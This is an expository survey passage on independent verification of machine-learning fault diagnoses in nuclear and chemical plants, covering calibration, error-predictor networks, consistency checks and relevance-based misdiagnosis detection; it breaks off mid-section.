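# Independent verification of machine-learning fault diagnoses in safety-critical industrial plants

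## How plants diagnose faults, and why a machine's diagnosis needs checking

Fault diagnosis in an industrial plant means working out, from instrument readings and alarms, which component has failed or which process has gone wrong. In nuclear power stations and chemical works, control room operators do this, usually under time pressure. Researchers have trained neural networks to help them since the early 1990s, and some recent ones identify the right fault in more than 99% of simulated tests. But operators who act on a wrong diagnosis follow the wrong instructions, so they need a way, independent of the model, to judge whether a particular diagnosis can be trusted.

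Researchers study fault diagnosis in many systems, including chemical processes, bearings, gears and nuclear reactors. Several of the studies on abnormal events in nuclear plants come from one group at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea, and most of these use the same reactor design, the APR-1400, as their reference. Together they are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be.

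### From alarms to a procedure

An abnormal event is a fault that moves a plant out of normal operation but has not yet forced a shutdown. Readings start to drift, and those that cross a preset limit set off alarms. For each kind of abnormal event, the plant keeps an abnormal operating procedure, which gives written instructions and lists the symptoms and alarms that call for them. Its sub-procedures cover different causes. For example, the procedure for trouble in the charging water system, which feeds water into the reactor's cooling circuit, has separate sub-procedures for a tripped pump, a faulty valve and a leaking line.

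The crew has to match the symptoms it sees to the right procedure. *Abnormality diagnosis model for nuclear power plants using two-stage gated recurrent units* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that the APR-1400 reactor has 82 abnormal operating procedures with 224 sub-procedures. Each sub-procedure has an entry condition (the set of signs for which the crew should use it) that lists around 10 symptoms, making over 2,000 in all. Choosing a procedure is easier in an emergency, because once the reactor has shut down there are only seven emergency procedures and a flowchart leads the crew to the right one in several minutes. Abnormal events have no such flowchart, and nobody can compare the current readings with more than 200 entry conditions in the time available, so operators tend to rely on knowledge and experience.

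Many abnormal events also look alike. Lee, Lee and Lee (2021) point out in *A convolutional neural network model for abnormality diagnosis* that dozens of key readings are enough to identify an accident, while abnormal events require more than a thousand because they have so many possible causes with overlapping symptoms. Less severe faults can also take longer to confirm. Operators can confirm a large leak in a charging system pipe within a couple of minutes. If the leak is small, the first alarm may take several minutes to sound, and Kim and colleagues put the time to confirm the event at tens of minutes.

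A wrong choice may only waste time, but it can also let the abnormal event grow into an emergency in which the reactor shuts down and the plant goes to hot standby (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Consistency check algorithm for validation and re-diagnosis*). *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model* (Shin and Lee) stresses the economic loss from such a shutdown. The consequences can be much worse when a misdiagnosis coincides with a mechanical failure. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, the operators did not realise it, and their response aggravated the accident that melted part of the core.

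*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tests a general-purpose language model that handles abnormal situations in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a benchmark in control engineering. In one run, the composition of the incoming reactants shifted while the plant was producing above its usual rate. The model, set to low reasoning effort, misdiagnosed the fault as a sticking valve. Acting on this misdiagnosis, it switched on the wrong protective loops and kept correcting setpoints. The liquid level in one vessel rose to its safety limit, and the plant tripped (shut itself down automatically). At high effort, with the same disturbance and measurement noise, the same model identified the composition fault and kept the plant running.

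That is one pair of runs, and Alhazmi does not claim a measurable effect from it. In the same study, a simple table of rules kept the plant within its limits in all 15 of the most dangerous runs but identified the cause in only 2 of them. So a plant can sometimes stay within its limits without a correct diagnosis. It is less clear that a nuclear crew could count on this, because the crew chooses which procedure to open based on the diagnosis.

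### How a diagnosis model is built

A diagnosis model is a machine-learning system that identifies an abnormal event from plant measurements. It learns from examples, but real ones are very scarce because plants rarely suffer abnormal events, operators keep their data confidential, and researchers can't deliberately break a valve in a working reactor to collect data. They therefore use a full-scope simulator, the kind of program operators train on. Lee and colleagues start with a simulated plant running normally at 100% power and choose a malfunction, such as a valve stuck open or a leaking pipe. They set how severe it becomes and how quickly it develops, run the simulator while recording the chosen readings once a second, then freeze it and save the result. A script repeats this hundreds of times with different settings.

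In their 2022 study Kim and colleagues recorded 2,829 readings for 60 seconds per run, which is 169,740 numbers, and made 300 runs for nearly every sub-procedure. The 2020 model worked from 1,004 readings, also over a minute. Its inputs went through three steps before any diagnosis came out:

1. A rescaling of every reading to its own range, so that a pressure in the hundreds does not swamp a valve position of 0 or 1.
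2. A compression of the readings into 20 combined quantities by principal component analysis, a standard method that exploits the fact that many readings rise and fall together. The 20 quantities kept more than 99.99% of the variation.
3. A gated recurrent unit network, which is a neural network that reads a sequence second by second and carries a memory forward. Its output is one probability for each event it knows.

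A first network of this kind picks the procedure, and a second, specific to that procedure, picks the sub-procedure.

The first network selected the right procedure 99.8% of the time on held-out simulator runs. On the same data, an ordinary neural network was right 95.9% of the time and a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, 75.6%.

### Why a high test score does not settle the matter

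The 99.8% figure covers 10 of the 82 procedures. The 2022 study covered up to 19, and its model of the same type scored 98.3%.

In the 2022 study, the researchers put every fifth run of each sub-procedure into the test set. Neighbouring runs differ by small steps in the severity or timing of the fault, so almost every test run closely resembled runs in the training data. A high score on such a test mostly shows that the model can fill the gaps between simulated runs. All runs started from full power. The researchers also discarded runs in which no alarm sounded or no reading changed within the minute, which may well have removed some of the slow, small faults that give crews the most trouble.

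Sensor noise can also cause a model to misdiagnose faults. A simulator calculates smooth curves, whereas readings from a real flow meter jitter. Shin, Kim and Lee (2021), in *Abnormal state diagnosis model tolerant to noise in plant data*, trained a model on clean simulator data for eight abnormal events and then added random noise to the test runs. Accuracy fell from over 99% to 78% with 1% noise, 56% with 2% and 41% with 3%. They estimated the noise in real plant data at about 2.9%, but this figure is less certain than the steep fall in accuracy, because they had no access to confidential plant records and relied on a published comparison for a single event, a feedwater pump trip.

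Shin and colleagues partly remedied the problem by adding noisy copies of the runs to the training data and smoothing the test data with a moving average. One version of the model recovered to about 85% accuracy at 3% noise, so it would still be wrong in about one case out of seven. These methods also don't correct other differences, such as a transmitter that always reads slightly high or a single extreme reading. Cho and Lee, in *Robust Abnormality Diagnosis Model Considering Nuclear Power Plants Data Trends*, give the same general warning about moving from simulator to plant.

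Real data could settle how large the loss is, but there is very little of it. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) is unusual in using measurements from a working reactor, though that reactor, PUR-1 at Purdue University, is a research reactor, not a power plant.

A plant can also produce an unseen event, which is a kind of event absent from the training data. A standard diagnosis model has no output for it and will name some known event instead. Even for known kinds of event, performance tends to fall as conditions move away from the training examples. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) reports this for a related task, predicting how an accident will unfold. Over 1,100 test scenarios, the error tended to be larger the further a scenario lay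 from the training data.

Finally, a model can diagnose a fault correctly for the wrong reasons. Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* that high accuracy does not show whether a model has learned the relevant features. A network might recognise a leak from a quirk in how the simulator computes an unrelated temperature, and it would pass every test on that simulator.

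### The model's own confidence

Every diagnosis already comes with a probability, and the obvious check is to distrust the low ones. This helps less than one would hope, and the reason starts with how the network calculates the number. It first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each known event and then applies the softmax function, which *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence for Gear Fault Diagnosis in Motor Drives* (2024) also uses for a gear-fault classifier:

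$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax forces every output to lie between 0 and 1 and all of them to sum to 1, as *The Bayesian Confidence (BACON) Estimator for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) explains. If three events have raw scores of 5, 2 and 1, their probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Subtracting 10 from each score gives −5, −8 and −9, as might happen if the readings resembled none of the three events. The probabilities stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The 0.94 therefore means that the readings are much more like the first event than the other two, not that the first event is 94% likely.

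The two claims agree in practice only if the model is well calibrated, which means that nine in ten of the diagnoses it gives with probability 0.9 are right, and likewise for every other value. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that a modern image classifier was more accurate than a much older one but had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while the older one's confidence matched its accuracy. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that some of the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions (filters that slide across the input), and concluded that architecture strongly affects calibration. Neither result carries over directly to a recurrent network that processes reactor data, so somebody has to measure calibration for each model. *A Trustworthy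 Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) still describes poor calibration as a common problem in industrial diagnosis, one that could lead maintenance staff to act on confident but wrong results.

The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by a single number $T$, chosen on a separate set of examples, before applying softmax. With $T = 2$ the 0.94 above drops to 0.74. The top-ranked event stays the same, so the model makes the same mistakes as before with different confidence, and many of those mistakes can keep a high confidence. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applied temperature scaling to all its classifiers so that the confident errors it searched for would not be artefacts of bad calibration. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) found that false alarms from a fault detector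 for a rocket engine's electrical system had a confidence of around 0.85 even after calibration. That figure is high partly because the detector raised an alarm only above 0.75. The faults it missed had noticeably lower confidence, so the confidence was still somewhat informative.

Calibration describes how often diagnoses are right on average, so even if it is perfect, a crew looking at one diagnosis with a probability of 0.95 cannot tell whether it is the one in twenty that is wrong. Calibration fitted on simulator runs also may not hold in a real plant.

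### What makes a check independent

A checker is any model, rule or person that judges whether a diagnosis should be trusted. It is independent to the extent that it can be right when the diagnosis model is wrong. Four questions give a rough measure of its independence.

- Does the checker use other data? A second network that learned from the same clean simulator runs will probably stumble over the same plant noise.
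- Does it use another method? A rule taken from the written procedure, or a mass balance (water in must equal water out plus whatever accumulates), will fail in different places from a neural network.
- Does it use other sensors? If a flow transmitter reads low, every checker that relies on it gets the same false number. A misleading indication of the relief valve's position was part of what went wrong at Three Mile Island.
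- Does it involve other people? Engineers who choose the training faults and also write the checker bring the same ideas about what can go wrong. An operator is a different person, but one who has already seen the model's answer may simply accept it, a tendency known as automation bias.

A checker that uses a different method from the model can still miss the model's errors, so what it examines also matters. Alhazmi's system had a validator, a separate program that worked very differently from a language model. It tested each proposed action against fixed limits and, for larger changes, against a six-hour simulation of the plant. In the run that ended in a trip, every action the model took had passed the validator. But the validator did not test whether the valve was really sticking, and its simulation did not include the actual disturbance.

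### Counting what a checker gets right

A diagnosis is right or wrong, and a checker either flags it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes. In a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues, a model misdiagnosed 33 of 1,978 test runs. The researchers then used a rule to check the model's outputs for signs of trouble.

| | Checker flags it | Checker lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis wrong | 7 | 26 | 33 |
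| Diagnosis right | 0 | 1,945 | 1,945 |

The catch rate is the share of misdiagnoses that the checker flags, here 7 out of 33, or 21%. The false-flag rate is the share of correct diagnoses that it wrongly flags, here 0 out of 1,945. Judging a checker requires both rates, because one that flags everything has a perfect catch rate and one that flags nothing has a perfect false-flag rate, though both are useless.

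The paper reports that the misdiagnosis rate fell from 1.67% to 1.31%. This is correct, but it obscures the fact that the checker missed roughly four in five misdiagnoses. The counts are also small, because accurate models leave few errors on which to test a checker. If we treat the runs as independent, catching 7 of 33 misdiagnoses is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 11% to 38%.

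False flags matter more than their rate suggests, because correct diagnoses far outnumber misdiagnoses. Suppose a different checker caught 80% of the misdiagnoses in this test and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct diagnoses. It would raise about 26 justified flags and 97 false ones, and a crew would soon learn that four out of five flags are false. That proportion depends on how often the diagnosis model errs. If the model's accuracy in a noisy plant were nearer to 41% than to 98%, the same checker's flags would nearly always be justified.

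### What a relevance score is

Several of the checks examine what led the model to its diagnosis. A relevance score is a number that shows how much one measurement contributed to that diagnosis. Usually, a positive score means the measurement pushed the model towards the diagnosed event, a negative score means it pushed the model away, and a score near zero means it made little difference. The full set of scores for one diagnosis is called its explanation pattern.

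Suppose a model diagnoses a leak in the charging line. An engineer would expect the diagnosis to rest mainly on the charging flow and the level in the tank that supplies it. If the highest scores belong instead to the pressure in the turbine's condenser, at the other end of the plant, something is probably wrong, even if the model gives the leak a probability of 0.99.

Maged and colleagues describe one of many ways to compute such scores, called LIME. It makes many slightly altered copies of the readings, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum are the scores. An older technique shuffles the values of one measurement across a test set and records how much the model's error grows. This shows how much the model depends on that measurement in general, but does not explain any single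 diagnosis. The two kinds of score can disagree. On a small invented data set with ten measurements, Maged and colleagues found that LIME ranked the measurements noticeably differently from a method that scores the model as a whole.

A high relevance score for a temperature indicates that the temperature influenced the model's output, not that it caused the fault. The score may also be inaccurate.

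The main kinds of check are these:

- comparing the diagnosis with the output of a second network, or applying a rule about how the model's own outputs should behave
- testing whether the explanation pattern fits the event the model has named, for example with scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network to the measurements
- testing whether the relevance scores are accurate in the first place
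- comparing the diagnosis with engineering knowledge, such as the symptoms in the written procedures
- recognising an event as unlike anything in the training data

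## Checking the diagnosis model's output with a second network or a consistency rule

The easiest checks to add use only the readings that go into the diagnosis model and the numbers that come out, so they need no new instruments or engineering knowledge. In the early 1990s, researchers at Iowa State University trained a second neural network to predict the diagnosis network's error. Kim and colleagues used a simpler rule in 2022, which flags a diagnosis when the model's probabilities fluctuate over the course of a minute. It caught 7 of 33 misdiagnoses.

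### Training one network to predict another's error

In *Neural Network Recognition of Nuclear Power Plant Transients*, Bartlett, Danofsky and colleagues (1993) report on the first year of the Iowa State project to build a diagnostic adviser for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. Keehoon Kim and Taher Aljundi, who wrote the chapter on error prediction, used ten transients (events that disturb a plant's steady running) from the training simulator of another plant, San Onofre in California. These included a broken steam line and a loss of coolant, which are much more severe than an abnormal event and probably easier to recognise.

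The diagnosis model was a small network that turned 33 readings into four numbers, and each transient had its own code of four zeros and ones. Suppose the right code $y$ is 0, 1, 1, 0 and the network's output $g$ is 0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2. The usual measure of the error is the root mean square of the differences:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}(g_j - y_j)^2}$$

Here it is about 0.16. Nobody in a control room has the right code to compare with, so the second network, the error predictor, has to estimate the error from the readings.

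Training the error predictor is awkward because a network does well on the examples it learned from. Its errors on those examples are tiny, and an error predictor that learned from them would predict almost no error anywhere. Kim and Aljundi got around this with stacked generalization, a technique that Wolpert had published in 1992. It goes as follows:

1. Take the 113 training examples, each a snapshot of the 33 readings, and set one aside.
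2. Train the diagnosis model on the other 112 and run it on the snapshot left out.
3. Record how far the output is from the right code. Also record how far, and in which direction, the snapshot lies from the most similar of the 112 training examples.
4. Repeat until every snapshot has had its turn.
5. Train the error predictor to reproduce the recorded errors from 66 numbers: the 33 readings and the 33 differences from the nearest example.

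Bartlett and colleagues interpret one minus the predicted error as the confidence in a diagnosis. They count a diagnosis as assured when the predicted error is below 0.1, a limit they call arbitrary. The predicted error measures the distance between two codes, so a value of 0.1 does not mean that nine in ten such diagnoses are right.

The diagnosis model identified all ten transients, some immediately and one only after 62 seconds. For six of them, the predicted error was already below the limit when the model reached the correct diagnosis. For a seventh, the error fell below the limit one second later, and for the broken steam line, 31 seconds later. One transient imitated the Three Mile Island accident, with a stuck-open valve on the pressurizer (the vessel that controls the pressure in the cooling circuit) and no high-pressure water injection. The model diagnosed it correctly immediately,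 but the predicted error stayed above the limit for about a minute.

The remaining transient, a turbine trip from 50% power, never received an assured diagnosis, although the model identified it within a second. Bartlett and colleagues attribute the high predicted error to the fact that all the other transients had started from full power. This was strictly a false flag, but an excusable one, since the diagnosis rested on a single recording from that power level and an engineer would want to know that before relying on it.

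This trial cannot establish what share of misdiagnoses the second network would catch. The researchers tested both networks on the same ten recordings from which they had drawn the training snapshots, and the diagnosis model was right about all ten after the opening seconds, so there was no lasting misdiagnosis to catch. Even the six cases without delay are ambiguous. The published delays are measured from the moment the diagnosis became correct, so the predicted error might have fallen below 0.1 while the diagnosis was still wrong.

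### Series association

Holding out one snapshot at a time meant training the diagnosis model 113 times for ten transients, and an adviser for a whole plant would need far more examples. *Error prediction for a nuclear power plant fault-diagnostic advisor using neural networks* compares two ways of splitting the San Onofre data. Keehoon Kim's 1994 dissertation under Bartlett, *Reliability assessment of nuclear power plant fault-diagnostic systems using artificial neural networks*, then developed a new design for the error predictor and two ways of choosing the splits that require less computation.

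*Error Estimation by Series Association for Neural Network Systems* (Kim and Bartlett, 1995) defines the new design as a supplementary network, placed in series with the main network, that learns to predict the main network's error from that network's inputs and output. For the San Onofre model, this would have meant 37 inputs (33 readings and four outputs) instead of 66, and no search for the nearest training example. Including the output makes the error predictor easier to train because it doesn't have to work out the diagnosis model's output for itself, although in principle the output adds no information, since the same readings always produce the same output. A later checker in the same family is a classifier trained on explanation patterns.

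As the method developed, it was tested on more transients. *Nuclear power plant fault-diagnosis using neural networks with error estimation*, a 1994 conference summary, covers 22 transients from the Duane Arnold simulator. A 1996 journal article with almost the same title, *Nuclear power plant fault diagnosis using neural networks with error estimation*, covers 33 scenarios of 25 transients, ranging from a broken steam line to an event in which the reactor fails to shut down when it should. It reports tests at various severities and with noisy data, and says the method gave more accurate confidence information than earlier schemes with considerably less computing. It concludes that the error estimate is a useful measure of a diagnosis's validity. That is encouraging, but a catch rate and a false-flag rate would support a stronger claim.

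Reifman (1997) reviewed 34 publications in *Neural Networks and their Application to Nuclear Power Plant Diagnosis* and found that Kim and Bartlett were still the only people in the nuclear community who had studied how to verify and validate such networks. Reifman also reported that networks of the usual type can be confidently wrong about unseen events. This may limit how much an error predictor can help, because it is also a network. It learned only from errors on known transients, so it could easily predict a small error for an unseen one.

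Kim suggests using a large predicted error as a sign that the diagnosis model needs more training data. This works only if unfamiliar readings produce large predicted errors, as they did in the trial of a turbine trip from 50% power. The error predictor in that trial received the distance to the nearest training example, which directly measures how unfamiliar the readings are. Series association, the newer design, omits this distance and may therefore be better at judging familiar transients but worse at detecting unfamiliar ones.

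### A wrong procedure leaves only wrong sub-procedures

Kim and colleagues' consistency check uses the second stage of their diagnosis model to test the first, so it needs no error predictor. The first network picks a procedure, and the second picks a sub-procedure within it. If a steam generator tube is leaking but the first network selects the charging water procedure, the second can only choose between pump, valve and line faults in the charging system, all of which are wrong. Kim and colleagues argue that the sub-procedure probability is then unsteady, whereas after a correct first choice the probability of one sub-procedure stays close to 1.

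They plotted the second network's probabilities over the minute for diagnoses that had failed and found several patterns. When the model misdiagnosed a tube leak as charging water trouble, several sub-procedures appeared one after another. When it misdiagnosed a fault in the reactor makeup water tank as trouble in the circulating water system, the probability fell sharply. A leaking relief valve misdiagnosed as a makeup tank fault produced no clear sub-procedure at all. From these patterns they derived three filters, here with the limits they finally chose:

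- **Average:** the mean probability after the first 30 seconds is below 0.5.
- **Drop:** the probability falls by more than 0.1 between the middle of the minute and its end.
- **Minimum:** the probability sinks to 0.1 or lower at some point in the minute.

Different filters target different patterns, so tripping any one of them is presumably enough to raise a flag. The check needs the full minute of data, so the answer comes slightly later than from a model that reports as soon as it has a leading diagnosis.

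When a diagnosis is flagged, the program makes a new one. It rules out the first-choice procedure by setting its value below zero, then selects the second-ranked procedure. The network for that procedure picks a sub-procedure, and the filters run again on the new probabilities. In principle this can repeat until a result passes, but Kim and colleagues stopped after one re-diagnosis.

### Results with two types of network

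Kim and colleagues built the whole model twice from the same simulator runs, once with gated recurrent units (GRU) and once with long short-term memory (LSTM), a related type of network. They tested both versions on the same 1,978 test runs, which covered 19 procedures with 34 sub-procedures.

| | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnoses | 33 | 16 |
| Misdiagnoses flagged | 7 | 13 |
| Catch rate | 21% | 81% |
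| Correct diagnoses flagged | 0 of 1,945 | 0 of 1,962 |
| Flagged cases corrected by re-diagnosis | 6 of 7 | 13 of 13 |
| Misdiagnoses that passed the check | 26 | 3 |
| Accuracy before re-diagnosis | 98.33% | 99.19% |
| Accuracy after re-diagnosis | 98.64% | 99.85% |

Re-diagnosis corrected all but one of the flagged GRU cases. That case remained inconsistent, so the crew would at least have known that the model had not produced a reliable diagnosis.

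Re-diagnosis worked so well because the right procedure had ranked second in 19 of the 20 flagged cases. A crew could get much the same benefit by choosing between the top two procedures itself whenever a flag appears.

If the filters flag a correct diagnosis, automatic re-diagnosis discards the right procedure and selects a wrong one. The wrong procedure would quite likely pass the second round of filtering, since 26 of 33 wrong procedures in the GRU version produced a steady enough probability to pass. This never happened in the test because the filters flagged no correct diagnosis, but the risk makes the false-flag rate more important here than for a checker that only warns the crew.

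### Why the catch rates differ so much

Chance is hard to rule out as the explanation for the jump from 21% to 81% between two similar networks. If each run counts as an independent trial, 13 out of 16 is compatible with a true catch rate between about 57% and 93%, compared with 11% to 38% for the GRU version. But neighbouring runs closely resemble each other, so a single weakness in the model could produce half a dozen near-identical misdiagnoses, which the filters would then catch or miss together. Kim and colleagues do not break the 49 misdiagnoses down by event, so they might represent 49 separate failures or fewer than ten.

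The difference may also have little to do with the type of network. During development, Kim and colleagues trained each version's procedure network five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the training data and testing on it. The LSTM network's accuracy ranged from 99.2% to 99.9%. The GRU network scored 100% twice and 95.4% once. Because accuracy varied this much between training runs, comparing one finished GRU model with one finished LSTM model cannot show whether the difference comes from the type of network or from chance in training.

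More basically, a wrong procedure can come with steady probabilities. A network that separates valve faults from pipe leaks has learned a boundary between the two. Readings from a quite different event can fall far to one side of that boundary for the whole minute, so the probability is high and steady and the filters don't flag it. How often this happens depends on which events the procedure network confuses, and that can differ from one trained model to the next.

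The check is even harder for eight of the 19 procedures, which have only one sub-procedure in the test. The second stage would have nothing to choose between, so its answer would always look consistent. Kim and colleagues therefore pooled the eight into three groups, each with a shared network. One of these networks distinguishes steam generator tube leaks, relief valve leaks and a faulty recirculation valve on the main feedwater pump.

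This may let some misdiagnoses through. If the first stage misdiagnoses a tube leak as a relief valve leak, the shared network may well give the tube leak a high, steady probability, because it learned from tube leaks as well. The three filters measure only steadiness, so all of them would pass the diagnosis even though the two stages gave different answers. Comparing the answers directly would catch the mistake.

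### Were the thresholds set on separate data?

Test results overstate how well a checker performs if its designers tuned it on the same cases. Kim and colleagues write that they chose the thresholds empirically after trying 12 combinations. They varied the limit for the average from 0.5 to 0.7 and the limit for the minimum from 0.1 to 0.2, and measured the drop from either the 10th or the 30th second.

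With the chosen combination of thresholds, the sensitivity study lists 9 flagged misdiagnoses and no flagged correct diagnoses for the GRU version, and 8 and 1 for the LSTM version. The final results, which use the same thresholds, are 7 and 0 for GRU and 13 and 0 for LSTM. A separate tally of the patterns in inconsistent results totals 10 for GRU and 8 for LSTM.

The two sets of counts could not have come from the same model, thresholds and runs. The researchers may have retrained the models between the two stages or used other runs for the sensitivity study, but they do not say which. If they used other runs, the final test is fairer than it might appear. If they only retrained the models, the thresholds may have been tuned on the test runs, and retraining alone changed the number of LSTM misdiagnoses that the filters caught from 8 to 13. Either way, the 81% is not a stable property of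 the method.

The sensitivity study has a more useful result, which the differing totals do not affect. The number of flagged misdiagnoses was the same across all 12 threshold combinations, at 9 for GRU and 8 for LSTM. Stricter thresholds only added false flags, up to 24 with GRU and 47 with LSTM. So tuning the thresholds could improve only the false-flag rate, and the missed misdiagnoses were not borderline cases that a slightly stricter rule would have caught. If one tripped filter is enough for a flag, their average probability in the second half of the minute was at least 0.7. The catch rate may still be inflated for another reason. The researchers designed the filters after looking at graphs of failed diagnoses and do not say whether those failures came from the test runs.

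The study's most impressive result is the absence of false flags, but that result comes from clean simulator data. Random noise in the readings will probably make the second stage's probability fluctuate even when the diagnosis is right, and a fall of 0.1 is small. Kim and colleagues list both noise and the 63 procedures their model does not cover as problems to solve before anyone uses the method in a plant.

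### What the checkers share with the model

Neither checker is very independent of the model it checks. The error predictor receives the same readings as the diagnosis model and was trained on data from the same simulator. The two stages of the consistency check also share sensors and a training simulator, and the same team chose the faults, built the networks and wrote the filters. A false sensor reading may therefore lead the first stage to choose the wrong procedure and also make one of that procedure's sub-procedures look convincing.

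The second stage of the consistency check does a different task from the first. Its networks learned to separate causes within one procedure, or within a small pooled group, so they may respond to details that had little effect on the first stage's choice. This is enough to catch some confusions between known events. There is less reason to expect a flag when the simulator is wrong about how a fault develops, because both stages learned the same error.

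An early system in Reifman's survey made the checker more independent of the diagnosis model by using both a different method and different data. Ohga and Seki (1993) used a neural network to propose a fault from analogue readings, such as pressures and flows. An expert system, a program built on hand-written rules, then tested the proposal against digital signals of the plant's status.

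## Testing whether the explanation fits the diagnosed event

A misdiagnosis with a high, steady probability can still have an odd explanation, such as a charging line break diagnosed from the condenser pressure. *Ensuring Trustable Results through Misdiagnosis Detection with Explainable AI* (Shin and Lee, 2024) describes a checker that looks for such explanations. It computes a relevance score for every reading, then uses a second classifier to decide whether the pattern of scores is typical of the diagnosed event. On noisy simulator data, it flagged 88% of the misdiagnoses and about 3% of the correct diagnoses. The test included 5,755 misdiagnoses, compared with 49 in Kim and colleagues' test of their consistency check, but artificial noise probably caused most of the 5,755.

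### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

The relevance scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to explain image classifiers, and *Enhancing the Explainability of AI Models in Nuclear Power Plants* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues) applied it to models for nuclear plants. LRP starts from the score of one output and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the score among the neurons in proportion to their contributions, until the whole score is divided among the input readings.

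A neuron $j$ multiplies each value $x_i$ from the layer below by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds up the products and adds a constant $b_j$, called the bias:

$$z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

In the type of network that Shin and Lee used, a hidden neuron outputs $z_j$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. If neuron $j$ carries relevance $R_j$, then neuron $i$ deserves the fraction of it that matches its part in $z_j$. A neuron usually feeds several others, so its relevance is the sum of these shares:

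$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Without biases, the shares of each $R_j$ add up to $R_j$. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevance scores of the readings add up to the output score. A bias absorbs some relevance or adds to it.

A hypothetical network distinguishes between two faults using the rise in charging flow, $x_1$, and the rise in humidity in the reactor building, $x_2$. It has two hidden neurons, no biases, and one output score for each fault. The score $s_L$ is for a leak inside the building in the letdown line, which drains water from the reactor's cooling circuit, and $s_C$ is for a charging line break outside the building.

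$$h_1 = 3x_1 - 2x_2 \qquad h_2 = x_1 + 4x_2$$

$$s_L = h_1 + 2h_2 \qquad s_C = 3h_1 - h_2$$

Suppose the flow reading is 1 and the humidity reading 0.5. The hidden neurons output 2 and 3, so the letdown leak scores 8, the charging line break scores 3, and the network diagnoses a letdown leak. LRP traces the 8 back as follows:

1. Of the 8, the first hidden neuron supplied 2 and the second supplied 6. These are their relevances.
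2. The first neuron's value of 2 consists of 3 from the flow and −1 from the humidity, so its relevance of 2 splits into 3 and −1.
3. The second neuron's value of 3 consists of 1 from the flow and 2 from the humidity, so its relevance of 6 splits into 2 and 4.
4. The flow gets 3 + 2 = 5 and the humidity gets −1 + 4 = 3, which add up to 8.

The explanation pattern for this diagnosis is therefore (5, 3).

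The division by $z_j$ causes trouble when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. If they contribute 3 and −2.99, then $z_j$ is 0.01, and each unit of relevance splits into 300 and −299. Bach and colleagues prevent this by adding a small positive number $\epsilon$ that moves the denominator away from zero:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the shares shrink to about 27 and −27. They now add up to 0.09, so the epsilon term has absorbed 91% of the relevance that reached this neuron. Neurons with larger sums lose a much smaller fraction. In the invented network, the pattern changes from (5, 3) to (4.73, 2.88).

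The choice of $\epsilon$ therefore affects the pattern. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used 0.1 on a model of a simple chaotic system and describes that value as relatively large. This setting weakened the contribution of neurons with small sums, which made the scores smoother. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls the value of $\epsilon$ somewhat arbitrary and warns that it can add noise to an explanation or dampen it. This may matter less for a checker that learns from the patterns than for a person who reads them, provided that $\epsilon$ stays the same in training and in use.

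### The assumptions behind the check

Shin and Lee assume that the relevance scores for correct diagnoses of the same event are consistent, and that those for misdiagnoses are inconsistent.

The invented network shows why this might be true. In a real charging line break outside the reactor building, the flow might rise to 2 while the humidity stays at 0. The charging line break then scores 16 and the letdown leak 10, and LRP assigns all the relevance to the flow, giving the pattern (16, 0). In the letdown leak, where the flow was 1 and the humidity 0.5, the charging line break scored 3, and tracing that score gives (8, −5). The humidity counts heavily against a charging line break, and this never happens when that diagnosis is right. If the model had chosen the charging line break anyway, a checker who knew the usual pattern could have noticed the difference.

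The pattern of scores varies even among correct diagnoses of the same event, because the scores grow with the readings. In Shin and Lee's simulations, the severity setting for a charging line break runs from 10 to 100, so the patterns for this event probably vary widely. Comparing a diagnosis with one average pattern would be crude, which is a good reason to train a classifier on many examples.

A pattern can be consistent and still make no engineering sense. Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, applied LRP to a model for the same 15 events. When the model correctly diagnosed a steam generator tube leak, the most relevant systems included the essential service water system, which is not in the procedure's entry conditions. They treat this as a problem for operators and use a model of the plant's physical flows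 to remove such scores. Shin and Lee's checker would accept the same explanation if the service water system was relevant in most of the tube leaks it learned from. If the diagnosis model always recognises a leak from a quirk of the simulator, the checker learns that quirk as part of the typical pattern. The checker therefore tests whether the model reached a diagnosis in its usual way, which is a weaker test than whether its reasons are good.

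### Building the checker

The diagnosis model is a convolutional neural network that takes a snapshot of 391 readings, arranged by plant system, and treats it as an image. The image has two layers, one for current values and one for their recent changes, which Shin, Kang and colleagues measure over five seconds in their version. The network has three convolutional layers with ten filters each, followed by an output for each event.

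A second classifier then learns from this model's explanations:

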